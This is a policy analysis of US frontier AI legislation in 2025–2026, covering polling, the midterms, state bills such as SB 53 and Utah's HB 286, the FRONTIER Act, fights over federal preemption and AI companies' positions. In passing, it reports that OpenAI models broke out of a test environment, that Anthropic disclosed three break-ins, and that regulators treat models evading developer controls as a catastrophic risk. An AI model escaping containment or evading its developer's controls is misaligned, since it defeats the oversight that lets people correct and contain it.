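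The gap on Annenberg's question didn't grow in the first half of 2026. It was 24 points in February and March, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), but it is still too large to call AI a nonpartisan issue.

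The closest baseline for views on safety duties is an AI Policy Institute poll from January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans in that poll supported safety mandates for advanced models. By June 2026, support was 82% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans. The earlier question also included approval by a government board before release, so the small gap between the parties may reflect the change in wording.

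Republicans and Democrats had roughly similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become more hostile and Republicans more favorable, according to The Washington Times (2026), which reported on the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had also become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

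Democrats and Republicans also differ on some of the risks they see in AI. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. But 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, and the parties differed by 30 points on economic inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A sponsor who wants votes from both parties would do better to talk about hacking than about extinction or inequality.

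### The November 2026 midterms

The most quoted number from the midterms is that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) attributes it to an exit poll, and Lau and colleagues describe a similar result from NBC. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. These findings may not be independent, because American networks have often shared exit-poll interviews.

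The wording combines two subjects that voters may see very differently. A voter angry that a data center has raised their electricity bill would count toward the 56%, even if they have never heard of a frontier model.

Other surveys suggest there were many such voters. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

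Annenberg's surveys also show that views on data centers and views on AI regulation don't always change together. Between early spring and summer, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, a change that could be due to chance.

Voters also readily called other issues a "major factor" in this election. Roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026).

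Opposition to data centers may still have helped Democrats, who won both houses of Congress. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate to the Republican by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove data centers changed anyone's vote, since some people may have turned against both the Republicans and the projects Trump was promoting. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers. Those measures governed where companies could build and didn't change the safety duties of companies that train models.

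## How the approach won votes from both parties in the United States

Members of both parties have sponsored bills that apply only to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They agree more on whom to regulate than on why, and they disagree most about whether a federal law should stop states from adding their own rules. Pollsters haven't asked voters whether safety rules should cover only the largest developers.

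### The sponsors' reasons

Three House Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Each gave reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wanted to spare startups and said the bill would let smaller companies build things "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and said the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was more alarmed about the models themselves and called the situation "a four-alarm fire." Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform rules instead of a "fifty-state patchwork."

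Other reasons come mostly from politicians outside this group. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, distrusts the companies. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules." Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, distrusts them too, but her main concerns are children and the treatment of conservatives. In 2025 she opposed a ban on state AI laws because it could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, defends the right of states to act. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he calls them "laboratories of democracy."

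A high threshold lets people with these different aims accept the same bill. Franklin can tell a software company in Florida that the bill imposes no requirements on it. Someone who distrusts Google can see that Google would have to pay for audits, and someone worried about cyberattacks gets oversight of the models that are best at hacking. The threshold also limits the number of opponents. Few members of Congress have a frontier developer in their district, whereas a bill about uses of AI, like Texas's HB 1709, affects banks, hospitals and employers in every district.

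Child safety fits this arrangement least well, because a law on catastrophic risk doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. A sponsor can win over politicians who care most about children by preserving state child-safety laws, as the FRONTIER Act does, or by adding a child-safety duty to the same bill, as Fiefia did.

The sponsors also have different expectations for what comes next. Franklin praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies, while Subramanyam called it "only the first step" and said people would need more protection. Both can vote for the current bill, but they would probably disagree about a later one that lowered the threshold.

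### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's Democrats disagreed about regulating large AI developers before it became a national question. The state legislature, which they controlled, passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of several California Democrats in Congress. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed."

Governor Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models. In his veto message he argued that this could "give the public a false sense of security," since a smaller, specialized model might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not account for how people would use a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large model that answered questions about store opening hours, but perhaps none to a small one that helped run a power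 station.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and uses a revenue test to limit its heaviest duties to an even smaller group of developers. The exclusion of small models was therefore probably not his only objection to SB 1047.

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was how much the law demanded of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 dropped all three requirements and relies mainly on publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A crude threshold is easier to defend when crossing it mostly means more paperwork. Heim and Koessler make the same argument for using compute as a first filter.

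SB 53's finding about smaller developers and its yearly review of definitions also directly address part of the veto message. Newsom could defend signing the bill more easily because the experts he convened after the veto had recommended transparency rules of this kind.

### Votes in three Democratic states

The passage of the three state laws is limited evidence of cross-party support. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 could pass without Republican votes. When they passed, Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each chamber of California's legislature and about two-thirds in Illinois, and both governors were Democrats.

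New York's vote is more informative, although Democrats controlled the legislature there too. In June 2025 the state Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, and the only vote against it came from a Democrat. Republicans in the Assembly were divided, with 24 in favor and slightly fewer opposed.

These Republicans were voting on the first version of the act, which was stricter than the current law. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban the final law doesn't include. Their votes therefore can't be explained by the bill being mild. But legislators in the minority party risk little by supporting a bill that will pass anyway, and many of them probably gave it much less thought than its sponsors did.

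### Utah's HB 286

Utah is a better test because Republicans control its legislature. Fiefia, who used to work in sales at Google, introduced Utah's HB 286 in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used California's compute and revenue thresholds. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

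The bill also required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. A legislator who had never thought about biological weapons could support the bill because of this requirement alone.

A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, while Keith says Fiefia withdrew it. Both may be true if he withdrew it because the Senate wasn't going to pass it.

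HB 286 therefore suggests that Republicans in a conservative state were willing to regulate the largest developers when the decision was theirs, and that a Republican White House could stop them with a letter. The committee vote is only modest evidence of the state Republicans' willingness, since legislators often let a colleague's bill through committee and save their objections for the floor.

In June, after defying the White House, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. One local race can't show what voters thought of HB 286, but it gives other Republicans less reason to fear sponsoring a similar bill. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

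### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had championed the moratorium, under which states would have lost federal money if they enforced their AI laws. The House had already passed its own version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Cruz over a shorter moratorium with exceptions for child safety, decided the exceptions were too weak, and offered the amendment to strike the whole provision.

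The vote shows that almost no senator would publicly defend a ten-year ban on state AI laws when Congress had nothing to replace them with. People often cite it as proof that both parties want AI regulation, but that is a broader claim than the vote supports.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws doesn't show that 99 senators support safety rules for frontier developers. The moratorium would have also affected state laws on deepfakes, chatbots for children and automated hiring, so a senator who cared about any of these had a reason to vote against it. It was also clearly going to fail by the time of the vote, and even Ted Cruz, who had backed it, voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

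The vote also doesn't show that senators oppose preemption in general. Blackburn said states should keep their powers until Congress passed national protections, which leaves room for a federal law that overrides state ones. In September 2025, Cruz said his idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). Two months later, President Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

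### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

Some Republican senators want stricter federal rules than any state has enacted. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

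Hawley has spent years attacking large technology companies over their treatment of children and conservatives, and he presented this bill as a way to protect national security, civil liberties and workers.

The bill selects developers by compute alone, so a startup with no revenue would have to take part if it trained a large enough model. Franklin would probably object to that. The bill has not become law, and the two senators behind it are a much smaller coalition than the one behind the FRONTIER Act. Still, a prominent conservative has proposed mandatory testing before release, which makes it hard to describe frontier regulation as a Democratic project.

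### The White House

The Trump administration has opposed binding rules more consistently than Republicans in Congress have. On 11 December 2025, after Congress had declined to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous." According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed the order, but Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it.

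An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at every stage. But the order can make a law expensive to defend. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions, and Colorado replaced it with a milder one in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original law regulated uses of AI in matters such as hiring and lending, so the case doesn't show that a frontier law would be replaced as easily.

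In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The White House's attitude to the risks changed in April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In June Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share new frontier models with the government before release.

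Developers can choose whether to take part in that process, and the administration has kept to voluntary measures since. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that nobody can enforce in court. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

The White House also singled out a few very large companies and asked them for some of what Illinois requires by law. It disagrees with the sponsors of frontier bills over whether the government should be able to compel the companies and whether states should have any role. Trahan rejects the voluntary approach. "The Frontier Act is simple, it doesn't work on the voluntary system," she told CNN, as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

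### How the FRONTIER Act won and lost supporters

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI model development for three years. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that both parties must write the law for it to survive changes of Congress and president.

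Most of the reaction focused on the freeze. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against it, warning that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that, as written, its preemption made it worse than nothing.

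Hendrix reports that Ted Lieu and the other Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Lieu probably didn't object to the draft's covering only large companies, since seven weeks later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican, and that bill has a similar restriction.

Reps. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and narrowed the preemption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers only on the catastrophic-risk subjects it covers. It would not affect state laws that protect minors, general laws such as those on privacy, or rules for businesses that use AI. According to Trahan's office, this addressed the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft and now backs the bill. Other parts of the bill changed at the same time,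 but the group's change of mind suggests that preemption had kept some potential supporters away.

Pressure to act grew after the summer's incidents. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, joined 106 other Democrats in asking the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. "We need to get Jay's legislation done," he said, referring to Obernolte. Saxena also quotes Obernolte as hoping for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

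Then Democrats won the midterms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the bill would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues add that the bill would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. By 1 December Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan had not released the full text. Obernolte may object to the new duties as well as to the change in preemption.

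### Why a shared threshold doesn't settle preemption

Federal proposals since 2025 have varied widely in what they would stop states from doing:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that specifically regulate AI | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models | 3 years, unless Congress renews it |
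| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not specified |

California could enact the rule that Newsom recommended in November, which would require independent tests before a developer releases a frontier model. The June draft would have blocked this rule for three years because it applies before release. The July bill would probably block it too, because it would create a new duty concerning outside verification. Under Trahan's outline, California could keep the rule if the federal requirements were weaker.

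The July bill's effect on existing laws is less clear. It forbids "new" obligations, so a court might find that SB 53's current duties remain in force. But Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says the cost is especially heavy for small businesses. That is a reasonable worry about AI law in general but a weak one about frontier law, because the threshold already exempts small businesses. The companies that would have to read fifty frontier laws are best able to pay for it, and the three laws passed so far are very similar.

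A better argument is that the federal government should set the rules rather than the states. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can determine what people in Utah can buy, although they have no vote in California. Catastrophes can also cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match. States with different audit rules would also compete for the few people competent to carry out audits.

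But under a ceiling, if the federal rules prove weak or new dangers appear, nobody can strengthen them until Congress acts again. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on 1 December. He nevertheless accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wants states to keep their powers over issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. On that view, a good enough federal law could replace much of HB 286, but no such law exists, so he is bringing the bill back.

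The coalition's members had different reasons for supporting the approach. Those differences didn't matter when the only question was where to put the threshold, but they divide the coalition over whether federal law should limit what states can require. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China may prefer a single federal authority, while someone who believes in states' rights won't. A legislator who distrusts the companies has reason to suspect that they want a federal limit to escape stricter state laws.

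Preemption is also what Republicans and the industry would get in return for accepting federal duties. A federal law that replaced state rules would give developers one set of rules to follow instead of several. If it only set a minimum, developers would have to follow both federal and state rules, and Obernolte would have much less to offer colleagues who dislike regulation. Trahan, a Democrat, would have to show that the federal law is better than the California law it would replace.

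Judges would also have to work out whether a state's law meets the federal floor. Suppose the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours and let companies black out trade secrets, while a state required reports within 24 hours but let companies black out more. The state's law would be more protective on timing and less protective on disclosure, and a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan's outline doesn't specify which comparison to use.

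Butler, speaking at the same event as Fiefia, suggested that Congress could instead adopt the strongest protections any state has passed and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to legislate, and companies would in practice face close to a single standard. But the federal law would have to be at least as strict as Illinois's on audits and New York's on incident reporting, and then keep up with any stricter state laws that followed.

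### Proposals that go further

Some Democrats think the proposals under debate don't go far enough. On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require federal approval before any advanced model is released. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

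The bill still uses a threshold, but a lower one. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. At that level, the pause would apply to developers well behind the frontier and stop their work, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents. Casar assured people that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," but a company would have to wait to train a successor to it.

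Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed that AI companies get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. A company valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. This is also a size threshold, but market value doesn't reliably identify frontier developers, since many companies worth $1 billion have never trained a frontier model. Chartered companies could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, which would break up companies like Google. Jayapal is using size to limit corporate power as well as to identify dangerous models.

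These proposals have little chance of winning many Republican votes. They leave out most of what attracts Franklin and much of what attracts Obernolte, and the Los Angeles Times report describes the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass. They may help the FRONTIER Act by making it look moderate. They could also hurt it if progressives decide that passing a law based on transparency and audits would use up the best chance to pass something stronger.

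### After the midterms

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they will be able to pass a bill in the House without Obernolte or any other Republican. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers technology policy, expects that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the concessions their colleagues negotiated in this Congress.

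Democrats can't make law alone, though. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favor, that would still require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

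Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to write a light-touch law. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that would favor such a law anyway. But a bill that regulates few companies does have an advantage, since it is easier to find 11 Republican senators for the FRONTIER Act than for a national pause. This helps less on preemption, because the White House wants a national standard that replaces state laws and Trahan's outline would let the stronger state laws stand.

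Some House members are still trying to keep AI from becoming a party issue. In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. It has more than two dozen members. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

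After the elections, Democrats will also hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Those six states can copy SB 53 or SB 315 without Republican votes. An objection from the White House stopped Utah's legislature, but it is unlikely to stop a Democratic one. Each new state law would make a federal ceiling more valuable to the companies and harder for Democrats to concede.

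## Which companies support the approach and which oppose it

Frontier laws put their direct costs on the largest AI developers, yet two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have proposed federal versions. They disagree more about how strict such a law should be and how much it should leave to the states than about which companies it should cover.

### From SB 1047 to 2026

Most of the industry opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Google and Meta sent objections to its author, state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle frontier risks. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said California should probably pass it.

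Anthropic helped shape amendments to California's SB 1047, then gave the bill cautious support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred a federal law but argued that powerful AI would advance before Washington agreed on one.

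OpenAI has also moved toward supporting frontier rules, as long as they are federal. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a national law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Outside evaluators would examine the models, but the Institute for Security + Technology, which published Khan's analysis, notes that they could not block a release.

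These companies changed position partly because SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so a company could oppose the first bill and accept the second without changing its views much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research group CSIS, describes a pattern in which modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and stricter ones failed.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 | Position since |
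|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed SB 53; wants a federal law with a way to block dangerous models |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wants the states' main duties in a federal law that preempts the states |
| Google | Opposed | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Meta | Opposed | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Musk in favor | Signed the accord; sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions |
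| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Wants rules on harmful uses of AI, not on its development |

Signing a voluntary accord is weak evidence of what Google, Meta or xAI think about binding rules.

Trade groups have focused on preempting state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants a single national standard. But the Washington Examiner reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June draft from Reps. Obernolte and Trahan, which would limit the states. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

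### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed more than any state law yet requires. A developer that met its test of compute and size would have to assess its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developer would also have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed that framework, and publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. The report would also cover any in-house model that was substantially riskier than the models the developer sold.

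Each developer would also need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, test the most capable models, question the company, and publish its own opinion of the risk. Illinois's auditors only have to check compliance. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, making them harder to ignore than a state's $1 million fine.

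Anthropic lists several options for blocking a model and doesn't choose among them. Under one, a government agency could act if a developer hadn't published its reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first.

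The framework would not preempt state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, preemption would be narrow, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable under state law.

The framework defines reportable incidents narrowly. It includes any theft of a model's parameters, but it includes a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would probably not have qualified.

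### The October draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported the contents of the draft bill Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

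The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

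Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That includes Illinois's annual audit and most of what SB 53 requires.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |
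| Detailed rules written by officials | Almost none | Extensive, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| Auditors' access to information | Stronger, with auditors on a continuing basis | Weaker |
| State duties on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | New ones blocked |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft gives officials almost no power to write rules and a much weaker power to shut down a model in an emergency, though he thought it improved auditors' access to information. He also thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political support for safety rules had grown since July.

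Bullock acknowledged one good reason to limit officials' powers: a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The June suspension rested on export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The draft's limits on federal agencies might have prevented that suspension.

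But a judge can act only after officials have prepared a case, and the draft requires them to show more than the framework did. Anthropic's June framework described an agency that could act on a "significant risk" or a missing evaluation, while the October draft required the government to show an imminent catastrophe. A quick hearing could reduce the delay, but the court still couldn't act on a serious danger that was months away.

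Other critics were harsher than Bullock. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the case for regulating AI companies rather than models, called the draft "astonishingly bad." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules.

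Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft already let states protect children and whistleblowers and apply their ordinary liability rules. He said Anthropic would revise it to show more clearly that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress will vote only for a law that limits regulation somewhere. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a company that wants strong rules should make the concession in its opening offer.

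### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. For frontier laws, the charge goes like this:

1. The leading developers help to write the rules.
2. Rivals that grow past the threshold face costs that the leaders can more easily absorb.
3. The leaders persuade Congress to replace strict state rules with mild federal ones.

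People with opposing views on regulation make this charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, accused the company of using fear to win rules that would hurt startups. A year later Hashim, who thinks the draft bill contains too little regulation, wrote that it reads like a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns.

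The leading developers help write the rules. Anthropic influenced the amendments to SB 1047 and drafted a federal bill, and SB 53 requires safety frameworks like the ones major developers were already publishing. Some influence is hard to avoid because few other people know how to train these models. But a company is unlikely to suggest duties that it would find burdensome. A high threshold doesn't help with this because it only determines which companies have duties.

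The claim that strict rules mainly protect the leaders from rivals is weaker. Until a rival crosses the threshold, the leaders pay for full compliance while the rival has light duties or none. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which would be odd if such rules mainly protected them.

Compliance costs could still give the leading companies an advantage over one that has just crossed the threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that compliance takes 40 people who cost $500,000 each, or $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. The 4% would be a burden, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

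Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This is the best-known published figure, but it is of little use here because it doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance, and it covers all kinds of state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier developers. It also rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and the group's members want preemption.

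Some of Anthropic's proposals could hold back rivals wherever the threshold is set. The framework would set up channels for developers to warn the government and one another about unauthorized distillation of their models. This could stop a hostile state from copying a dangerous model, but it would also make it harder for competitors to catch up cheaply with the leading developers. A power to restrict models already in use would also cause problems for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall the models they have released.

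The claim about preemption is the strongest part of the charge. The threshold doesn't protect against it, because the state laws that Congress would displace cover the same few companies. Those companies would gain little if Congress displaced only today's laws, because the laws are very similar, but they would gain more if a federal law prevented California from adopting Newsom's proposals for mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns.

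Anthropic (2026) anticipated the charge when it announced a donation to a group that supports AI safeguards. It wrote that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. This answers Sacks well but does little to answer Hashim's objection that the scrutiny would be too weak.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

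Both sides of the industry also spent heavily on the congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. But CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both groups want some guardrails, and that Public First's co-founder Brad Carson would accept preemption of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law.

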